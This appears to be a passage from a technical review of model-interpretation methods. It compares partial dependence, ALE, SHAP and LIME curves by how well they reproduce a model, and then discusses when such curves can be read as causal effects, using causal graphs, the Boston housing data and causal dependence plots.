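Selbæk and Hammer propose a simpler check that keeps the PD curves and refits only their weights:

$$g_\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j\, c_j(x_j)$$

Least squares on the training rows gives the weights $\alpha_j$. With independent features, g is already the best additive function, so weights other than 1 can't improve the score except by chance. A clear improvement on held-out rows therefore suggests that the features are dependent. The check needs one extra regression and no estimate of how the features are distributed.

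The refitting gain can miss the problem, though. In the product example with a correlation of 0.9, the PD curves are flat, and reweighting a flat curve leaves it flat. The gain is therefore zero, even though an additive function could capture 99% of the variance and the curves capture none of it.

### Turning SHAP and LIME into curves

SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions at random points around one row and uses its coefficients to describe the features' effects.

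Both methods return a set of numbers for each row instead of a curve. To compare them with PD and ALE, Selbæk and Hammer plot each feature's numbers against its values, average them within 20 bins, and join the averages. For LIME, they first multiply each coefficient by the difference between the row's value and the feature's mean, which turns a slope into a contribution.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) show in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature's marginal SHAP value is its centred PD plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in (half of each two-feature interaction, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on). An additive model has no interactions, so SHAP recovers its components exactly, even if the features are dependent. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) likewise proves that the SHAP plot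 of a feature without interactions matches its PD plot up to a vertical shift.

If the features are independent, the interaction shares average to zero at each value of a feature, and the averaged SHAP curve is a noisier estimate of the PD curve. If they are correlated, part of each interaction remains in the curve. In the product example, the SHAP curve is $0.45(v^2 - 1)$, the same as the ALE curve, so it also recovers 98% of the variance, while PD recovers none.

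### Scores on synthetic and real data

Selbæk and Hammer used 9 synthetic designs and 13 real data sets, which have between 270 and 8,192 rows. Five of the real data sets have numerical outcomes, such as the strength of concrete. The other eight are classification tasks, such as detecting spam, and their curves show the predicted probability. For each data set, they trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits, using 75% of the rows for training and the rest for testing.

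Each synthetic design has 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features. Five designs have independent features, and interactions account for between 0% and about 75% of the signal's variance in these. Three others have a correlation of 0.30, 0.60 or 0.85 between every pair of features, and the last is a regression task with a correlation of 0.20. The table shows the percentage by which refitting the weights improved the PD curves' score.

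| Correlation | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (range over five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

As the proof predicts, refitting didn't help when the features were independent, however strong the interactions were. The gain from refitting grew with the correlation between features, but by very different amounts for different types of model, so an analyst can't compare gains between types. A forest also needs its own baseline because its gain is negative when the features are independent.

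At a correlation of 0.85, the unweighted PD curves scored 0.89 for the boosted trees and 0.91 for the forest, but only 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the smooth models extrapolate to more extreme values away from the data, which distorts the size of their PD curves, but they didn't test this. The high scores for trees don't mean that their curves match the real relationship, since Heiß and colleagues found a large bias in the PD curve of boosted trees at a similar correlation.

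The paper breaks the scores down by correlation only for PD. For the other methods, the evidence on correlation comes from comparing the independent designs with the real data. On the five independent designs, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than PD on average and lost on all five. On the real data, it scored 0.096 higher and won on 12 of the 13 data sets. The average scores on the real data were:

| Method | Curves added as they are | With refitted weights |
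| --- | --- | --- |
| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Refitting cuts SHAP's lead over PD from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the size of the PD curves rather than their shape. LIME gains the most from refitting because its local models shrink their coefficients towards zero.

The table also shows that refitting raised PD's average score by 0.103, about 15%, on Selbæk and Hammer's real data sets. This casts doubt on their claim that leaving the weights at 1 lowers R² by only 1–2% for typical correlations in real data. The 1–2% figure matches the synthetic design with a correlation of 0.30.

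ALE and PD don't differ significantly on the real data (p = 0.78), although ALE is meant to handle correlated features better. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions cancel ALE's advantage. In the product example, however, ALE does far better than PD because the features both interact and correlate. Noise could also explain the result, since the smallest data set has about 200 training rows, or about ten for each of ALE's 20 intervals.

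Since SHAP's values had to be averaged in bins, Selbæk and Hammer checked whether the averaging alone explains its lead. They averaged the model's own predictions in the same bins and refitted the weights. The score was 0.781, lower than for PD, ALE or SHAP, and they conclude that the advantage lies in SHAP's attributions. Averaging therefore isn't enough by itself, but it may still contribute. In the product example, averaging among rows with similar values gives the SHAP curve its U-shape.

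On correlated data, the additive share calculated from PD is also no longer an upper limit. Another method's curves scored higher in 48% of the comparisons on real data.

### The data set they left out

Selbæk and Hammer removed another real data set, magic_telescope, after seeing its results. The extreme failure of PD mentioned in the empty-corner case occurred with this data set's support vector machine, and the score was so low that it dominated every average that included it. R² can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a single failure can outweigh many good scores.

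They disclose the exclusion and admit that it removes the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. PD's average of 0.702 therefore covers only data sets on which it didn't fail catastrophically, and the true gap between PD and SHAP may be larger. Reporting medians, or each model separately, would have kept the data set without letting it dominate the average. An analyst with a single model learns little from an average and would do better to calculate the score for that model.

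### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

An explanation can reproduce a model and still be of little use to a reader. For example, Selbæk and Hammer note that a method that spreads its information over forty features would score well but overwhelm anyone trying to use it. Their test replaces an older kind of experiment in which people see explanations and then try to predict what the model will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments with 1,150 participants because it was unclear whether the usual performance metrics reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

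The test can also favour curves that absorb effects of correlated features, because it scores curves only at combinations of values that occur in the data. In the product example, setting $x_1$ to any value in every row leaves the mean prediction at zero. The flat PD curve shows this but scores 0, while the U-shaped curves score 98%. Their higher score is no reason to prefer them for learning what happens when only $x_1$ changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a SHAP plot shows how the prediction changes with a feature only if the model is additive, an assumption it calls unrealistic in practice.

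A low score is easier to interpret. It means the curves reproduce little of the model, so a reader who relies on them will often be wrong about its predictions, however clear the plots look. The score also drops when the curves are damaged. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each PD curve, the average score fell from 0.702 to −0.654. Complexity and sparseness, two common measures of how simple an explanation is, usually rated explanations damaged this way above the intact ones.

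The scores also help in deciding whether to use a complex model at all. Against the actual outcomes, the complex models reached an average AUC of 0.917, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900, and the summed SHAP and PD curves reached 0.895 and 0.890. Selbæk and Hammer take this as support for combining an accurate complex model with explanations. The results are at least as good a reason to use the additive model instead. It is nearly as accurate and its own curves describe it completely, whereas the complex model's curves leave out the interactions that make it more accurate.

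### Training a network to match a known curve

Sometimes an analyst knows the shape of a curve before training. Concrete, for example, gains strength roughly with the logarithm of its age. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, build such knowledge into the training of a neural network. Their method, published in July, minimises

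$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\text{PD}(v_m) - h(v_m)\big)^2,$$

where h is the known curve, $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the values at which the network should match it, and λ sets the weight of the constraint. If only the shape is known, as in h = a · ln(age) + b, the program alternates between training the network and estimating a and b. Unlike the prediction error, this penalty also covers off-data points.

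The choice of the $v_m$ matters a lot. Claes and colleagues used either the values in the training rows or evenly spaced values over the whole range of interest, including parts with no data. For concrete, they trained networks on 100, 50 or 25 samples and tested them on the rest. The constraint reduced the prediction error most with 25 samples and made hardly any difference with 100.

They then trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on 706 older samples. Unconstrained networks did badly. Matching the curve only at the training ages helped somewhat with 100 samples but made results worse with fewer. Matching it at evenly spaced ages kept the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. Predicting the pH of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity and other features gave a similar result. The networks saw only alkalinities up to 250 in training, while typical values run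 up to 8,000, and again only the evenly spaced constraint worked well.

In simulations, the constraint helped with complicated effects but made little difference for two linear ones, which the network already learned well from 50 rows. In one simulation with correlated features, networks with an evenly spaced constraint and 50 training rows predicted better than unconstrained networks with 300. The constraint slows training because the program has to recalculate PD as the network changes. However, Claes and colleagues intend it mainly for small data sets and suggest using a sample of the rows if necessary.

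The constraint fixes only the average curve. Individual rows' ICE curves can still rise or fall, and Claes and colleagues propose constraining those too in future work. They also tested a wrong assumption by using the square root of age instead of the logarithm. When the training data covered all ages, this removed the constraint's benefit, but the networks' PD curves still followed the square root they had been trained to match. A PD plot of such a network is therefore not evidence that the assumed shape is correct. For extrapolation beyond 15 days, the square root worked nearly as well as the logarithm, probably because any curve that keeps rising but flattens is better than unguided extrapolation.

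## House prices and causal graphs: when a curve describes the effect of a change

In 1978, Harrison and Rubinfeld gathered data on 506 areas around Boston to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. A city that plans to restrict traffic might train a model on these data and draw the PD curve for air pollution to learn how much house prices would change if the air became cleaner. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, argue that the curve can show this effect under certain conditions, although guides usually warn against using it this way. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, for example, tells clinical researchers that PD shows association, not cause and effect.

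### Causal graphs and back-door paths

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to the variables it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. For the Boston data, one might draw arrows from industry to pollution, from pollution to price, and from industry to price, since factories also bring noise. Industry is then a confounder, a common cause of the feature of interest (pollution) and the outcome (price). A mediator is a variable through which the feature affects the outcome. If being near the centre leads to more crime and crime lowers prices, crime mediates the effect of distance on price.

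Confounders distort simple comparisons. The table shows ten invented areas, with home values in thousands of dollars.

| Type of area | Clean air | Polluted air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residential | 4 areas, value 30 | 1 area, value 28 |
| Industrial | 1 area, value 20 | 4 areas, value 18 |

The average value is 28 with clean air and 20 with polluted air. Most of this 8-point gap comes from industry, because pollution lowers the value by only 2 within each type of area. To remove the influence of industry, an analyst gives the two types the same weights in both columns. Half of the ten areas are residential, so the adjusted averages are (30 + 20)/2 = 25 and (28 + 18)/2 = 23, and the gap shrinks to 2.

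In graph terms, the misleading part of the gap travels along the path pollution ← industry → price. A path that starts with an arrow into the feature of interest is a back-door path, and adjusting for industry blocks this one. Judea Pearl's back-door criterion from 1993 gives two conditions under which adjusting for a set of variables yields the causal effect:

1. The feature of interest affects none of these variables.
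2. Together they block every back-door path.

Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it. The collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it. Suppose a college admits people who are good at either maths or sport. Among its students, the weak mathematicians are mostly good athletes, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population. One of Zhao and Hastie's graphs contains the path $X_1 \leftarrow X_3 \rightarrow X_4 \leftarrow X_5 \rightarrow Y$. Adjusting for $X_4$ alone opens this path, and also adjusting for $X_3$ or $X_5$ closes it.

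### The same formula as partial dependence

Pearl writes do(x = v) for setting a variable to v from outside, as opposed to observing that it has this value. If the other variables C satisfy the back-door criterion, the expected outcome after such a change is

$$E[Y \mid do(x = v)] = \int E[Y \mid x = v, C = c]\; p(c)\, dc$$

Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the PD formula with the true expected outcome in place of the model's prediction f(v, c). Both formulas average over the marginal distribution of the other variables. In the table above, a model that predicts each cell correctly has a PD of 25 for clean air and 23 for polluted air, the same as the adjusted averages.

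A PD curve therefore shows the effect of changing a feature in the world if the model is close to the true expected outcome, the other features block all back-door paths, and the feature of interest affects none of them. Test accuracy is some evidence for the first condition, though not at off-data points. Checking the other two requires knowledge of the subject, which people who collect data for prediction often don't record.

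In the depression trial, random assignment removed every arrow into the treatment. If researchers recorded the other features before treatment began, the difference $D_i$ estimates the effect of the treatment for patients like patient i, and the main doubt is whether a model trained on 156 patients is accurate enough. Marital status wasn't randomly assigned, so the trial can't show that marrying would change a patient's response.

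The direction of the arrows matters even with only two variables. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who uses grades to predict how many hours each student studied. The curve rises with the grade, and the predictions may be good, but giving a student extra points doesn't change how long they already studied. The arrow from hours to grade is itself a back-door path, with no variable between the two to adjust for.

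The causal graph is easier to defend when someone chooses the feature last. Zhao and Hastie use data on 39,797 online news articles and assume that the editor chooses the tone of the title near the end, so the tone can't affect the article's other features. In the raw averages, articles with strongly positive or negative titles get up to 30% more shares, but the PD curve shows an effect of at most 10%.

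In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They assume that the data include all relevant variables, that the model reproduces the true probabilities, and that no feature is an effect of the outcome. Under these assumptions and a further technical one, they prove that switching a feature from 0 to 1 changes the average prediction if and only if the feature is a direct cause. An analyst then needs to know which features precede the outcome, but not how they affect each other.

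Cheng and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes and say that it extends to numerical outcomes, where it can fail. For example, in the simulation that opened the depression-trial case, $X_2$ directly affects the outcome, but its average effect is zero. Missing variables are a more common problem. A model that leaves out temperature would predict more drownings when ice cream sales are higher.

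### Pollution, distance and the price of a home

Zhao and Hastie trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a Bayesian tree model on the Boston data. Besides nitrogen oxides, the features included crime, industry, the number of rooms, the age of the homes, distance to jobs and highways, and the share of "lower class" residents. The PD curves for nitrogen oxides are nearly flat up to about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where predicted prices drop. All the forest's ICE curves drop there too and have similar shapes, which suggests an additive effect. Harrison and Rubinfeld had instead assumed that home values change smoothly with air quality.

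To read the drop as causal, Zhao and Hastie must assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block all back-door paths. They find it reasonable that the other features cause pollution and not the reverse, but this is doubtful for the share of lower-class residents. If richer people move away from dirty air, that share is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of pollution's effect on prices. House prices also influence who can afford to live in an area, so the share may be an effect of the outcome, which Cheng and colleagues rule out.

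Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a confounder missing from the data. It could also be an artifact of the models. All three consist of trees, which predict in steps, so their agreement on a sudden drop is weaker evidence than it seems. The Bayesian model's curve is also erratic between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a smooth model would be a useful check.

Distance to the city's employment centres gives a more striking result. In the raw data, homes further out are worth more. The forest's ICE curves fall with distance, although the fall is substantial only very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie explain this by separating two effects:

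- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the mediators respond to the change in the feature. Moving a home away from the centre may also mean less crime.
- The controlled direct effect is the change when the mediators stay at given values. Between two areas with equal crime, pollution and schools, people pay more for the one closer to work.

ICE curves show the direct effect at many settings of the mediators if there are no unmeasured confounders. The raw averages show the total effect if nothing influences both distance and price. Zhao and Hastie consider that condition plausible because location is unlikely to be a result of the other variables, but an unrecorded cause, such as the coastline, could have affected both where jobs are and what homes cost.

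An analyst who wants a PD curve to show an input's total effect can train the model on that input and the confounders, leaving out the mediators. The curve then includes the effect that currently passes through the mediators, which can be dangerous if decisions based on the model will change them. Zhao and Hastie describe an algorithm that learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs intensive care, it might send these patients home.

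### When a change spreads to other features

A PD curve can miss half of an input's effect. If the true outcome and the model are both $x_1 + x_2$, and the data are the rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) from the first case, the PD curve for $x_1$ keeps $x_2$ at its recorded values and runs through 3, 4 and 5, so its slope is 1. But if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, raising $x_1$ by one in the world also raises $x_2$ by one. The outcome then goes through 2, 4 and 6, so the true slope is 2.

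If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, changing $x_1$ does not change $x_2$, and the slope of 1 is correct. The same holds if a third variable causes both. The data and the model are identical in all these cases, so an analyst cannot determine from them which slope to expect in the world. The M plot has slope 2 in every case, which is correct only if $x_1$ causes $x_2$.

In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen simulated similar cases with random forests. Each effect is the sum of its direct causes plus noise. He used three noise levels and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rows, and repeated each setting 20 times. The slopes in the table follow from his formulas.

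| Causal graph | Slope in the world | PD slope of a perfect model | PD curves of the forests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z → X → Y | 1 | 1 | Close, except at the ends |
| Z → X, and both → Y | 1 | 1 | Close, except at the ends |
| X → Z → Y | 1 | 0 | Far too flat, and falling in 4 of 9 settings |
| X → Z, and both → Y | 2 | 1 | Rising, but too flat |

In the last graph, the gap between the forests' curves and the true effect grew with the number of rows, although more data normally helps. This is probably because a forest with more data separates X from Z better, which brings its PD curve closer to the direct effect of 1 and further from the total effect of 2.

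The direct effect also depends on which mediators the analyst includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a model that classifies photographs of people. If youth is the only concept in the explanation, its whole effect on the prediction counts as direct. If grey hair and glasses are added, part of the effect passes through them. If the explanation included every visible feature, the direct effect of youth would be zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

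### Causal Dependence Plots

To let the other features respond, an analyst has to specify how they would do so. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, add a causal model of the features, consisting of a graph and an equation for each arrow's effect. The outcome doesn't have to be part of it. The trained model stays the same, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each row, use the equations to work out the row's noise terms, meaning the part of each feature that its causes don't explain.
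2. Set the feature of interest to a grid value v.
3. Recalculate every feature downstream of it, keeping the row's noise terms.
4. Predict with the trained model and record the result.
5. Repeat for all grid values and rows, draw one curve per row, and average the curves.

The average is the total dependence plot. For the natural direct dependence plot, the analyst returns the downstream features to their recorded values before predicting. ICE curves and PD are computed the same way, and Loftus and colleagues prove that the plots are identical. They consider this the first causal interpretation of PD that is always valid. It applies to the model's prediction, but not necessarily to the real outcome.

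Their main example is a simulation in which parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

P is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.2. For a student with P = 1, F = 2.1 and a funding noise term of 0.1, a model that has learned the salary formula perfectly predicts a salary of 2.1 − 1 = 1.1. If P rises to 1.2 and funding stays the same, the prediction falls to 2.1 − 1.44 = 0.66. If funding instead changes with P, it rises to $2 \cdot 1.2^3 + 0.1 = 3.56$, and the prediction rises to 2.12.

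Averaged over all students, the perfect model's curves are $1.69 - v^2$ for PD and $2v^3 - v^2$ for total dependence:

| Parents' income | PD (direct) | Total dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.56 | 4.5 |

Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest on the simulated data. Its PD curve for income rose weakly, although the true direct effect is negative. Income largely determines funding here, so changing income alone soon produces combinations unlike those in the data, which probably explains the wrong sign. The total dependence curve largely avoids this problem because nothing else influences income in this simulation, so the altered rows resemble real ones if the causal model is right. The forest's total dependence curve was much closer to the true relationship, while the ALE and SHAP plots looked similar to the PD plot.

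With real data, too, a curve's direction can depend on the type of plot. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on protein measurements from human cells and used a published graph of how the proteins affect each other. As the protein PKA increases, the predicted level of another protein, p44/42, rises in the total dependence plot but falls in the PD, ALE and SHAP plots. Nobody changed PKA in this test, so it doesn't show which direction is right for cells.

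An analyst can also calculate total dependence for a variable that the trained model doesn't use, if the causal model connects that variable to the inputs. For example, a regulator could check whether predictions depend on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, through features that the characteristic influences. The PD curve for that characteristic would be flat because the trained model doesn't take it as an input.

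A wrong causal model gives wrong curves. Loftus and colleagues simulated data in which X affects two mediators, then deliberately reversed one of the arrows in the causal graph. The resulting plots were misleading even though the trained model had the correct form. When they used a linear regression that didn't fit the simulated relationship, the plots described the regression accurately but not the process that generated the data.

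An analyst who is unsure of the graph can draw the curves under several possible graphs. For breast tumour data, Loftus and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the graph, but it couldn't determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape. They drew the curves for both directions and for no arrow, and the total effect of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis differed noticeably. A PD curve would have been the same under all three graphs, which is an advantage for describing the model but means that the curve doesn't show the uncertainty about the effect of a change.

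### Changing the input instead of the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see no need for a causal model of the features when the question is about the trained model. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causes and effects among the true features. If an analyst overwrites one input, the others keep their values, so the expected output is

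$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(x = v)] = E[f(v, C)],$$

with C drawn from its marginal distribution. This is PD, and for the model's output it needs no assumptions about confounders or mediators.

Janzing and colleagues use this argument against conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as the ALE case showed. In their example, two features are always equal and the model returns the first, yet each receives half the credit.

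Their experiments add little to the argument. They trained linear models and counted a method as accurate if the credit it gave a feature was close to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Chen and colleagues show that this product is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal version was almost certain to do best.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management. They object that marginal averaging relies on points outside the data distribution and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes serious problems with both versions.

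*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) gives an example in which the data and the model don't determine the effect of changing an input. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model return $x_2$. Flipping $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed leaves the prediction unchanged. But if $x_2$ is generated as the product of $x_1$ and a third random sign, flipping $x_1$ in the world flips the prediction in every row, even though the data look exactly as they would if $x_1$ had no effect on $x_2$.

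Janzing and colleagues would reply that flipping the input $x_1$ still does nothing, which is the right answer for an audit of the program. PD describes what happens when a loan applicant types a higher income into the form and changes nothing else. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also pay off debts and move house, and the program will receive all the new values. Estimating the effect of the job therefore requires a causal model.

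Zhao also interprets ALE causally, as an accumulation of small direct effects. To read the curve as a direct effect in the real world, an analyst has to assume that no confounder affects both the feature of interest and the mediators.

### Overlap, or missing slices

Even with the right graph, adjustment needs suitable data. In the table of ten areas, the single industrial area with clean air supplies the value of 20. Without it, no data would show what clean air does for industrial areas. Causal inference therefore requires overlap, also known as positivity. For a treatment that people either receive or don't, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the condition as

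$$0 < P(\text{treatment} \mid c) < 1$$

for every combination c of the other features. For a numerical feature, every kind of case must have a chance of occurring at every value on the curve. This is the requirement that the data contain slices, or at least that enough data would. Zhao calls it "closely related to the extrapolation problem".

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) note in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that adding features makes it more plausible that the analyst has blocked every back-door path, but also makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose half of all people receive a treatment, and each of several independent yes-or-no features is a "yes" for 60% of treated people and 40% of untreated people. With one feature, a person with a "yes" has a 60% chance of being treated. A person with a "yes" on every feature has an 88% chance if there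 are five features and a 99.97% chance if there are twenty. The Swiss wage data in the first case showed the same pattern.

A flexible model hides this problem, and confidence intervals may not reveal it either. In tests in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), a standard interval contained the true effect less often as the region without overlap grew. Intervals that allowed the effect to differ between similar cases by up to a set limit remained reliable, but the analyst has to choose that limit.

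Even with overlap, the change itself must also be specific. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) lists well-defined interventions as a condition alongside positivity and the absence of hidden confounders. A city can reduce nitrogen oxides by closing factories or by fitting filters to them. Closing the factories also removes jobs and noise, so the two policies could affect house prices differently even if they led to the same pollution level.

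When $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, there is no overlap. The functions $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ fit such data equally well, but their PD curves for $x_1$ have slopes of 1, 2 and 0. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the total dependence plot has slope 2 for all three functions, because it changes both features together and so uses only combinations that occur in the data. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the plot keeps $x_2$ at its recorded values and matches the PD curve. In that case, no amount of such data can determine which of the three slopes is right.
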